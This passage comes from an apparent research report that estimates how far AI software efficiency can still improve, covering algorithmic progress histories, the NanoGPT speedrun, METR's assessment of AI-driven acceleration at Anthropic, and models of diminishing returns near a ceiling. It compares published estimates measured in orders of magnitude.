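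Textbook problems are also an unusual sample. Liu notes that they have received more study than most, so their solutions are more likely to have reached the limits of efficiency. Many are simple enough for people to prove what those limits are. Learning to do AI research is a messier task, and people have studied large neural networks for a much shorter time, so there is less reason to think they have found all the possible improvements.

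These histories also lack data on research effort, except for the Stockfish data behind the estimate of 0.83 for the returns parameter in chess. If fewer people worked on linear programming after 2004 because customers were happy, the slowdown is weak evidence about returns to research. A large automated workforce might have found the next improvement much sooner.

Fixed hardware weakens the comparison in the other direction. The blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas and need faster computers to find out which work. It predicts that after individual processors stopped getting much faster, algorithms that run on many processors at once should keep improving, while single-processor algorithms should improve more slowly. Algorithm Wiki reports that more problems have had parallel improvements than single-processor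 ones since the 1980s. This fits the prediction, but the pattern began about two decades before processor speeds levelled off, so something else must explain part of it. If the post is right, past software progress on all of these problems needed hardware growth, even where researchers measured the two separately.

Mixed-integer programming is probably the closest match to AI software. Its solvers are general-purpose, depend on heuristics, and have to do well on typical problems rather than the worst ones. They improved by 5.9 OOMs in 24 years, just below the bottom of Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs for the remaining headroom in AI. Practical software can therefore improve that much even when the worst case stays intractable. None of the practical histories here shows a gain near 16 OOMs. The only gains that large in the survey are over brute-force methods.

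The solvers' total also starts from the crude programs of 1991, while estimates of AI headroom start from software that has already improved a great deal. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain in language modelling between 2012 and 2023, or 4.3 OOMs. If AI software's total gain only matched the solvers' gain by 2015, it would have had about 1.5 OOMs left in 2023, though this is a poor forecast because the solvers were still improving in 2015 and both starting dates are arbitrary. But citing the solvers as evidence for another 6 OOMs in AI means assuming that AI software will gain over 10 OOMs in total, far more than the solvers had gained by 2015.

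## Checking current efficiency records for signs of a limit

If AI software were close to its efficiency limit, researchers should be getting smaller gains from each round of work. Public contests track how fast people can train a small model to a fixed standard, and two companies have released data on how AI is changing their own research. Progress in the best-known contest has slowed a great deal, but a nearby limit is only one possible reason.

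### What an approaching ceiling would look like

The clearest test is to fix the target and hardware and measure how much each doubling of cumulative research effort improves the result. In a hypothetical contest, training first takes 64 minutes. In one version, the returns parameter r stays at 1. In the other, no method can take less than one minute, and each doubling of effort halves the remaining distance to that limit, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

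| Doublings of effort | Training time if r stays at 1 | Training time with a one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.3 |

The fourth doubling of effort makes training twice as fast with constant returns, but only 1.3 times as fast near the limit.

Most records list dates instead of effort, which can be misleading. A team of constant size that has worked for one month doubles its cumulative effort after one more month, then after another two, then four, then eight. Even if each doubling brings the same efficiency gain, the gains come further apart, and a chart of efficiency by date flattens although no limit is near.

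Progress can also seem to stop when test scores are already close to 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve. Progress may also seem to stop because people lose interest in a problem, as perhaps happened with linear programming after 2004, or because some of the measured time goes to steps such as loading data, which a better learning algorithm can't shorten.

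Faster growth in research effort can also hide an approaching ceiling. If r falls from 1 to 0.5, researchers can still double efficiency every year if they quadruple their cumulative effort each year instead of doubling it, whether by hiring more people or by using AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Larger training runs can hide a ceiling too, because some inventions save more at larger scale. A contest with a small model and fixed hardware removes the effect of scale, but not the effect of growing research effort.

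### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model can use about 124 million parameters per token, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The contest began in May 2024 with a 45-minute run based on code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records. Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which collects posts by Yiping Wang, reports that a team called Recursive used AI to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

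| Date | Record | Cumulative speed-up | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x | |
| January 2025 | just under 3 minutes | 15x | 2 months |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31x | 13 months |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35x | about 20 months |

This looks like a contest approaching its limit, but constant returns could produce much the same pattern. If contestants put in the same effort every month, cumulative effort roughly tripled between January 2025 and June 2026, or doubled about 1.6 times. Speed doubled 1.2 times over the same period, so r would be about 0.7, not far from the 0.83 that Epoch AI estimated for chess. The true value could be quite different, because nobody recorded how much effort went into the contest, and its history leaves out failed attempts.

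Progress was also uneven. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note on public records in several fields, finds little progress in the speedrun from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September. The record is now less than half the time that someone might have taken for the limit in August 2025, which was a little under three minutes.

Early progress was fast partly because contestants could use ideas that already existed. Ideas they imported unchanged from papers and software libraries account for 6.7x of the 31x gain up to March 2026, while adapted ideas account for 3x and invented ideas for 1.6x. These factors multiply, and the classification is subjective. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, the optimiser Muon (a rule for adjusting the parameters during training), which developers later used for much larger models such as Kimi K2. About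 a third of the later records introduced something new. So progress slowed partly because contestants used up a backlog of known ideas, and how long that took doesn't show how many ideas remain undiscovered.

### Algorithms and engineering in the speedrun

Contestants can shorten training by reducing the arithmetic it requires or by making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record-setting run needed. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else contributed only about 1.1x between 2024 and 2026.

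*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for individual changes in 2025. Ten machine-learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total. The largest savings, about four seconds each, came from varying how far back the model looks in the text and how much text it processes at once. Six engineering changes saved about nine seconds, three of them from a faster program for calculating attention. Nine seconds is only about 5% of a three-minute run, which is consistent with Gundlach's low figure. The two kinds of savings can't be fully separated, though, because better engineering sometimes makes a new algorithm practical. For example, one early record became 30% faster when a contestant switched to a library for flexible kinds of attention.

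Engineering may have contributed little because Karpathy's code was already well optimised in 2024. Gundlach estimates that improvements other than fewer FLOP and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training GPT-2 by about 2.25x between 2019 and 2024, though the inputs are uncertain enough that the gain could have been almost zero. As with the kernel in the earlier example, engineering can't make the software run faster than the chip's peak speed. There is no known limit of this kind on how far the number of FLOP needed to reach a loss of 3.28 can fall.

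Gundlach also points out that the contest's time includes preparing the chips' programs and loading data, which will matter more as runs get shorter. If these steps took five seconds, they would make up 0.2% of the original run but over 6% of a 77-second run. A learning algorithm ten times as efficient would then shorten the 77-second run to about 12 seconds, a gain of only about 6x. Gundlach therefore recommends measuring FLOP and the amount of training data instead of time in future.

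The best information on effort comes from a variant of the contest in which entrants can change only the optimiser, the training schedule, the parameters' starting values and some other settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked on this variant for two weeks. They completed about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 chip-hours, and reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. That is a 2% gain, or less than 0.01 OOMs. The gain may be small because little room remains for changes of this kind. It may also reflect the agents' own limits, as in *CoEvoBench*, if they are better at adjusting settings than at finding new ideas.

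Even if 77 seconds were close to the limit for this contest, larger models could still have a lot of room to improve. The rules cap the size of the model and fix both the training text and the target loss, so the contest measures only how far the compute needed for one modest ability can fall. Gundlach found that the contest's improvements also helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly less than they helped the small model. The contest's founder thinks that some of them won't work at larger scale. Gundlach expects progress in the contest to hit limits eventually, but considers several more orders of magnitude of improvement entirely possible, especially if contestants can make larger changes to the architecture.

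### Other fixed targets

Other contests show mixed results. In one, entrants race to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using a single chip. An AI system from the company Hiverge recently cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a large gain when so little time was left to save. The Hutter Prize rewards better compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia, and nobody has improved its record since October 2023. Its rules forbid graphics chips and limit memory and running time, so the record may reflect what those rules allow more than what is possible. Entrants may also have moved on to other problems.

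*How much has discovery accelerated?* compares seven such series, including mixed-integer solvers and chess engines. Gurobi's last four yearly releases made its solver 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and that rate has not clearly increased. None of the seven series shows a clear acceleration since AI systems began contributing, although reports of software discovering new optimisations have become common.

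This lack of acceleration would be evidence of falling returns if AI help had greatly increased the research effort. But contributors credited AI with only five improvements in the main NanoGPT contest and one 0.6% speed-up in Stockfish, so the extra effort may have been small. AI developers may also be keeping their best discoveries secret, and public contests can't show whether progress inside those companies is speeding up.

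### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic, Claude made the code about 3 times as fast (0.5 orders of magnitude) in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast (1.7 orders of magnitude) in April 2026.

This shows that Claude became much better at optimising code, but the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. The earlier 3,000-fold gain from using a standard matrix library, for example, didn't advance the best available software. The 3x result in 2025 was well below the limit, since a later model reached 52x on the same task. The 52x result could be close to the limit if the best possible result is 60x, or far below it if the best is 10,000x.

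Anthropic can't apply the 52x gain to its main training runs, because its engineers have already optimised the code for those runs. AI systems have made much smaller gains on already optimised code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation more than 15% more efficient (0.06 OOMs) through its work on a small model for speculative decoding. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. To learn about the ceiling from such gains, researchers would need to track them on the best current code and compare each gain with the effort it took.

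### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that AI research faces diminishing returns and is unlikely to produce a runaway self-improvement loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures suggest a smaller shortfall, at least about 1.7x, because they put the productivity gain at 9% per index point and the required gain at 15% or more.

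Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how often its models complete real research tasks without help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and about the same in July alone. But Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 16 times as long, or about four hours. He also notes that Anthropic's chart of Claude's research work shows no AI research tasks that Claude completed autonomously.

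These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems can already run a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence about how much AI software can still improve, because a system that needs frequent help from people can still help them find large efficiency gains. The success rate at OpenAI could also have stayed flat while the models improved, if researchers gave better models harder tasks that would still take a person the same time. Naam acknowledges that the tasks at OpenAI differ from those in the benchmarks, and he says that forecasters, including him, could again be underestimating progress.

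Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the chart's axes. Naam uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on its index correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete. Suppose each additional five points takes twice as much research as the previous five. A chart of index points against research would flatten, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. But a chart of task length against research would show a straight line, because each doubling of research doubles the task length. Neither chart would show r, which requires plotting doublings of software efficiency against doublings of cumulative research. Even a reliable estimate that r is now below 1 wouldn't show where the limit is, since efficiency can keep rising for many orders of magnitude while progress slows.

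### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

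Some public evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

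METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. If so, progress from software and data must have sped up by more than 1.9x. For example, if growing computation accounted for half of the earlier progress and continued to contribute at the same rate, progress from software and data had to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

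This doesn't contradict Naam's evidence about autonomy, because Anthropic told METR that AI was mostly speeding up human researchers, not working alone. It makes sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic less likely, but increased research effort could have offset them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If effective research effort rose 12-fold and the pace of progress doubled, the exponent λ in the earlier growth equation would be only about 0.28. But the productivity figure comes partly from informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. A low λ could also come from researchers competing for the same chips, not from a nearby limit.

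METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that was likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. At the 2.8x pace, another year would use up about 1.3 OOMs if software efficiency previously rose 3x a year, or 2.8 OOMs if it rose 10x. If progress did continue that fast, the headroom would have to be at least that large. That would count against the lowest published estimates, which are around 2 OOMs, but wouldn't help to choose between estimates of 6 and 16 OOMs. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check it either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic's chip supply also kept growing, so the finding might not hold on fixed hardware.

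Some readers have extrapolated much further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways the forecast could fail. Even if AI reaches that point on schedule, its rate of progress then wouldn't show how much further it could improve. In the earlier made-up example with 6 OOMs of headroom, progress was fastest when 3 OOMs remained, and someone who measured only the speed of progress couldn't have told whether the ceiling was 3 OOMs away or 13.

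## Comparing and combining the published estimates

The published estimates of total headroom range from less than 2 OOMs to 17. A simple average would mean little, because the estimates measure from different starting points, one covers only deep learning, and most of the others rely on the same comparison with the human brain.

### The estimates

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of mental work to automating all of it. Davidson's median estimate was that training an AI system to do all mental work would take 1e36 FLOP. *GATE* compares this with the 1e24 FLOP of human lifetime learning and gets a gap of 12 OOMs. This gap leaves out any further gains from algorithms more efficient than the brain's.

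*GATE*'s own ceiling, from March 2025, is much lower. The model caps the total gain in software efficiency from the start of 2025 at a factor between 50 and 1e8 (1.7 to 8 OOMs). The default cap is 1e4 in the parameter table but 1e5 in the text that explains it. On a logarithmic scale, 1e5 is close to the middle of the range, while 1e4 matches the paper's extrapolation of past progress.

Forethought's note of February 2025 gives 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. It starts from a 1e29 FLOP training run, which is 5 OOMs above human learning, and adds 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used 4 to 10 OOMs for those improvements, which gives the total of 9 to 15 mentioned earlier. In August 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gave 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation of AI research. Davidson and Houlden also call this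 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. They attribute only half of that growth to software, so at past rates software alone would take 12 to 32 years to produce the same gain.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) states that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. It also states that the upper limit on efficiency is probably far above the brain's, but gives no figure for that limit. The factor of 100,000 is for a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 1e29 FLOP. For Grok 4, the gap was about 500x.

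The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes AI progress as eventually levelling off at "the limits of intelligence", but gives no figure for how many orders of magnitude away those limits are. It focuses on how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, in the expectation that this skill will drive most of a software-only loop.

| Source | Date | Quantity | Starting point | Method | OOMs |
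|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | Training efficiency, up to human level | A 1e36 FLOP run | Brain | 12 |
| Forethought | February 2025 | Training efficiency | A 1e29 FLOP run | Brain, plus guesses about gains beyond it | 9 to 17 |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | Software efficiency within deep learning | Start of 2025 | Judgement, after looking at the trend, the brain and ImageNet | 1.7 to 8, default 4 or 5 |
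| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | Training efficiency | A 1e29 FLOP run | Brain | More than 5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Training efficiency, as extra capability | Full automation, with a 1e28 FLOP run | Brain, plus guesses about gains beyond it | 6 to 16 |
| AI Futures | December 2025 | AI capability | Full automation | None given | None given |

According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only loop would last for more than one OOM of progress. Their view doesn't belong in the table because it is about when the loop fades, and it could be true even if the ceiling were very far away. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, the first three doublings take 28 months and the fourth takes another 32, so the loop fades after about one OOM, whether 2 or 15 OOMs remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a loop may stall before the ceiling.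 If it were equally likely to stall at any doubling on the way, it would cover half the headroom on average.

Some published figures are forecasts of progress rather than estimates of the limit. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, training efficiency rises by a factor of 1e9 within a decade. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that AI efficiency rises by 3 to 7 OOMs by 2035 in most of its simulations. These forecasts can come true only if there is at least that much headroom, so someone who accepts *GATE*'s default of 4 or 5 OOMs has to reject the part of each forecast that exceeds it.

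### Converting to one starting point

Full automation of AI research is the most useful common starting point, since that is when a software-only loop could begin. For the estimates based on the brain, the conversion is simple. If the first system that automates research takes a training run of T FLOP, then

OOMs left before software matches human learning = log₁₀(T) − 24

Davidson's 1e36 FLOP cancels out of this calculation. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, better software increases the effective compute that each physical FLOP provides, and the example uses 2020 software as the baseline. If a developer reaches 1e36 FLOP of effective compute with a physical run of 1e28 FLOP, software has gained 8 OOMs since 2020. That leaves 4 of the original 12 OOMs, the same gap that Davidson and Houlden use. If the physical run took 1e30 FLOP instead, 6 OOMs would be left.

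Forethought's range falls by one OOM because it starts from a run ten times larger. *GATE* counts from the start of 2025, so the progress between then and full automation has to be subtracted from its estimate. Davidson and Houlden's figure for that progress, 3 OOMs, is a guess.

| Source | OOMs left at full automation, if it takes a 1e28 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| Davidson | 4, up to human level only |
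| *GATE* | −1.3 to 5, default 1 or 2 |
| Forethought | 8 to 16 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | More than 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 |

If the number is negative, deep learning reaches its limit before software has improved by the 3 OOMs. Developers would then need more chips, or a different kind of learning, to automate AI research.

Converting the estimates to the same starting point widens the gap between the defaults in *GATE* and the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range from 6 or 7 OOMs to 9 or 10, with *GATE* lower. The estimates also differ in scope, since *GATE* applies its software factor to all computation, including inference, while the rest measure training. Forethought expects gains outside training to raise its total somewhat. However, the inference savings estimated for DeepSeek's V3 shouldn't simply be added to that total, because better training already reduces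 the compute needed to run models.

### Why GATE's ceiling is so low

*GATE* considers three rough arguments before choosing its range. The ImageNet calculation, which uses the wrong value for the number of data points, suggests 10 OOMs. The comparison with the brain suggests 12. The third argument extrapolates from training efficiency in language and vision, which has risen about 0.4 OOMs a year, or roughly 4 OOMs since 2014. *GATE* considers it more likely than not that software will gain another 4. The final range tops out at 8, below the first two estimates, and the default is close to the third.

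The main justification for this is that the estimate covers only deep learning. The human brain shows that some algorithm can learn very efficiently with 1e24 FLOP, but that algorithm may be nothing like a neural network trained by today's methods. We therefore can't assume that deep learning can match the brain's efficiency, and we have even less reason to assume that it can exceed it by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

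But "deep learning" is a broad category that includes both LSTMs and Transformers, so *GATE*'s ceiling should leave room for another invention as valuable as the Transformer, and for much better training data. Open Philanthropy describes Davidson's 2023 framework as one in which developers only improve and scale up the current approach, and the framework's gap to the brain was still 12 OOMs. So restricting an estimate to the current approach doesn't by itself make it low. *GATE* also gives a lot of weight to the past trend in setting a parameter it calls "highly speculative".

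The trend argument can be made more precise. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere along the total progress that software will ever make, measured in OOMs. Then

chance that at least x more OOMs remain = past OOMs / (past OOMs + x)

Given 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of past software gains, there is a 50% chance of at least 4 more, a 33% chance of at least 8 and a 20% chance of at least 16. If software gains another 3 OOMs before full automation, the past total at that point will be 7, and the chance that at least 6 more remain will be 7/13, or 54%. Davidson and Houlden treat those 6 OOMs as certain.

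This rule is the most independent evidence here because it uses neither the brain nor the ImageNet theorem. It is also very crude, because the answer depends on the year counting starts and today may not be a typical point. The past gain on fixed hardware might also be closer to 2 OOMs, which would cut the chance of 8 more OOMs from 33% to 20%.

### One comparison behind most of the high estimates

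Davidson, Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Davidson and Houlden all divide the size of a future training run by 1e24 FLOP. That number comes from Cotra's 2020 report and is based on an estimate that the brain does about 1e15 FLOP per second, which Davidson's report calls a standard median estimate. If the brain actually did 1e17 FLOP per second, each estimate of the gap to human learning would shrink by 2 orders of magnitude.

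The estimates also share contributors. Davidson worked on three of the four, and MacAskill co-wrote Forethought's February note, which he and Moorhouse cite when they argue that the limit lies beyond the brain. The note's range of 4 to 12 OOMs above the brain comes from a draft of Davidson's later paper.

Averaging several estimates partly cancels their independent errors but not their shared ones. Four estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 contain about as much information as 1.1 independent ones (4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.9)). The 0.9 is only illustrative, but the true correlation must be high, because all four rely on the same brain estimate and two use the same training run. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that any of them is right.

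AI Futures points out that Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* used the brain to estimate how much training human-level AI needs, as Cotra had done. Its own model instead extrapolates from METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. This could replace the guess of 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP with an estimate based on measurements of AI, but it wouldn't show how efficient the best possible software is.

### The dispute over gains beyond the brain

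The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs above the brain has drawn the most criticism. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader said they could find no argument for that range after two careful readings. They asked why the gain from better learning rules should stop at 30x and not 3 million, or the gain from better data at 300x and not 3,000. Known physical limits hardly constrain either figure. The reader worried that the simulations and growth equations would make people think the forecast rested on much more evidence than it did.

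Davidson replied that the figures came from interviews and guesses and that a much wider range would be fair. He described the factor for better learning rules as "especially ungrounded" and a catch-all for every other possible improvement, and he added caveats to the paper. He also thought that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate, which suggests that little work had gone into it.

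But he didn't accept that the paper contained no evidence. He argued that readers can follow the reasoning behind some of the factors, such as the claim that the brain gets too little data for its size. He added that the interviewees could have named no important improvements beyond the brain, but they named several that might be large. It seems fair to count the interviews as some reason to believe that the brain isn't optimal, but a list of plausible improvements is very weak evidence about whether they add up to 3 OOMs or 13.

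The paper originally gave the sum of the high ends as 12 OOMs, then set the top of its range at 10 to allow for double counting. Another reader added up the factors and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the top at 10, which raised the allowance for double counting from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument. The 12 in Forethought's February note probably came from the same addition error.

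This second reader didn't think even 14 was extreme as a limit on what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had started far behind what evolution had achieved. He estimated that a brain does about 5e13 FLOP per joule and that Landauer's principle allows about 3e19, which leaves roughly 6 OOMs above the brain. This energy limit applies to hardware and doesn't tell us how much the learning algorithm could improve.

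Forethought has the same problem when it adds software to hardware. Its February note puts the total for software, better chips and more chips at about 24 OOMs using energy available on Earth. Software accounts for 13 of these, and it is the only one of the three not calculated from physical limits or available energy.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt its own high figures. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no much larger gains over any period. The second reader noted that this measures downward gains, while the 6 to 16 OOMs are upward. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high limit. Upward gains can be larger, as they were when Transformers replaced LSTMs, though the difference there was one OOM rather than ten.

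He then tested an upper limit of 16 OOMs above the brain instead of 10. The chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of compressing more than ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%. The upper limit therefore matters mostly for the most extreme outcomes.

A wider range, meant to cover every plausible value, should also extend downward. Davidson and Houlden assume that each of their seven factors gives at least a threefold gain, but if Cannell is right about the brain, most of those gains are near zero and the total could be as low as 2 OOMs.

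### Combining the estimates

The standard method for combining independent measurements, which gives more weight to those with narrower ranges, works badly here. If the converted ranges of *GATE*, Forethought, and Davidson and Houlden are each treated as the 90% interval of a bell curve, the weighted average is 6.8 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 9.0. That interval is narrower than any of the three ranges, and its centre lies above *GATE*'s entire range and below Forethought's entire range. Leaving out Forethought's estimate, which nearly duplicates Davidson and Houlden's, lowers the centre by more than 2 OOMs, to 4.5.

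A better approach is to build one estimate from the brain comparison and combine it with *GATE* as an alternative possibility. Davidson and Houlden's estimate has two parts, 2 to 6 OOMs to match human learning and another 4 to 10 beyond it. They treat every total from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely. That would follow if each part were spread evenly over its range and the two were perfectly correlated, so that a large gap to human learning always came with large gains beyond it.

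The gap between AI training and human learning may be smaller when the room for improvement beyond the brain is larger. If the brain does more computation than the central estimate, AI training is closer to human learning, but the brain is also less efficient and so further from the ceiling, which doesn't depend on how much computation brains use. If the two parts moved in exactly opposite directions, their total would always lie between 10 and 12 orders of magnitude. But the same optimism could lead someone to guess high for both, so treating them as independent is a reasonable compromise.

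Correcting for double counting matters more for the central estimate. The gains beyond the brain add up to 2.8 to 8.6 OOMs, instead of 4 to 10, if one leaves out coordination between AI systems, counts the differences between people as part of better learning rules, and uses the lower estimate of 0.9 to 1.6 OOMs for the gain from more data.

The last step allows for the possibility that automated researchers with fixed chips never get past the limits that *GATE* sets for deep learning. The example gives that case a uniform distribution from 0 to 5 OOMs, since a negative value makes no sense once AI has automated research.

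| Assumptions | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison, parts rise and fall together | 6.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Parts move in opposite directions | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Parts independent | 7.5 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| Independent, with up to 16 OOMs beyond the brain | 8.2 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| Independent, less double counting | 6.3 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that *GATE*'s limits hold | 2.5 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
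| The same, with a 30% chance | 0.8 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 0.5 | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Dependence between the two parts changes the width of the range from 9 OOMs to less than 2 but doesn't move the median. Removing double counting lowers the median by 1.3 OOMs. The chance given to *GATE*'s limits, which nobody has a good way to estimate, has the largest effect on the low end. Even a 10% chance cuts the 5th percentile from 6.3 to 2.5 OOMs.

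The median in the last row, about 5 OOMs, is also misleading. It sits in a dip between two humps, one below 5 OOMs and the other centred near 10, with only about 2% of the probability between 5 and 6.3. Someone who gives both views equal weight should expect a headroom of either a few OOMs or about ten, depending on whether AI researchers can find something much better than current deep learning.

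## Modelling how returns fall as the ceiling nears

Two software-only loops with the same headroom can slow down at very different points. If the returns parameter, r, falls steadily from the start, progress may begin to slow with most of the possible improvement still ahead, whereas progress keeps accelerating almost to the end if r stays high until just before the ceiling. Nobody has observed AI software approaching its ceiling, so modellers have to assume a formula for how r declines.

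### The rule for successive doublings

The simplest published formula comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Davidson and Houlden start with an equation for the growth of software, S:

growth rate of S = constant × (labour^α × compute^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

Labour is the thinking that goes into research, and researchers use compute to run experiments. The exponent α measures how much research depends on thinking rather than experiments, and λ and β play the same roles as in Epoch AI's growth equation.

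After full automation on fixed hardware, labour grows in proportion to S and compute stays constant. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα−β). Doubling S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last one. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. That makes β equal to p/r, and the rule becomes

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

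The parameter p measures the gain from parallel labour. Their central value is 0.3, the product of a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, so doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. They know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but p affects how sharply. The table of doubling times near the start of this report used a p of 1, so with r at 2, each doubling took 71% as long as the one before. If p is 0.3 instead, each takes 90% as long, so progress accelerates much more gently.

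To model a ceiling, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 2.4 and the ceiling is 36 doublings away, r falls by about 0.07 with each doubling.

### Where acceleration ends

Under this rule, r is proportional to the distance that remains, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Halfway to the ceiling, r has halved. If r0 is the starting value, r reaches 1 when a fraction 1/r0 of the distance is left, so

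share of the distance covered when acceleration ends = 1 − 1/r0

That share is 17% for an r0 of 1.2 and 58% for an r0 of 2.4. Neither p nor the distance to the ceiling affects it. With 11 OOMs of headroom, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration ends after 1.8 OOMs if r0 is 1.2 and after 6.4 OOMs if it is 2.4. Doubling r0 therefore moves the turning point by more than 4 OOMs, and estimates of r are easily uncertain by a factor of two.

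### Three ways for returns to fall

*GATE* handles the ceiling differently. It takes the growth rate that software would have without a limit and multiplies it by

(log of ceiling − log of S) / (log of ceiling − log of starting S)

This factor is the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. Halfway there, software improves half as fast as it otherwise would. The model treats spending, rather than AI labour, as the research input, but the same factor can slow a loop in which AI systems do the research.

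A third possibility is that r hardly changes until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden mention this as one way their own assumption could be wrong.

The table compares the three forms over 11 OOMs, with 3.3 doublings per OOM and p = 0.3. Speeds are relative to the starting speed. In the last column, the first doubling takes 11 days, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

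| Starting r | How returns fall | Acceleration ends after | Peak speed | Time to cover the first 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | r falls in equal steps | 6.4 OOMs | 5.3x | 5 months |
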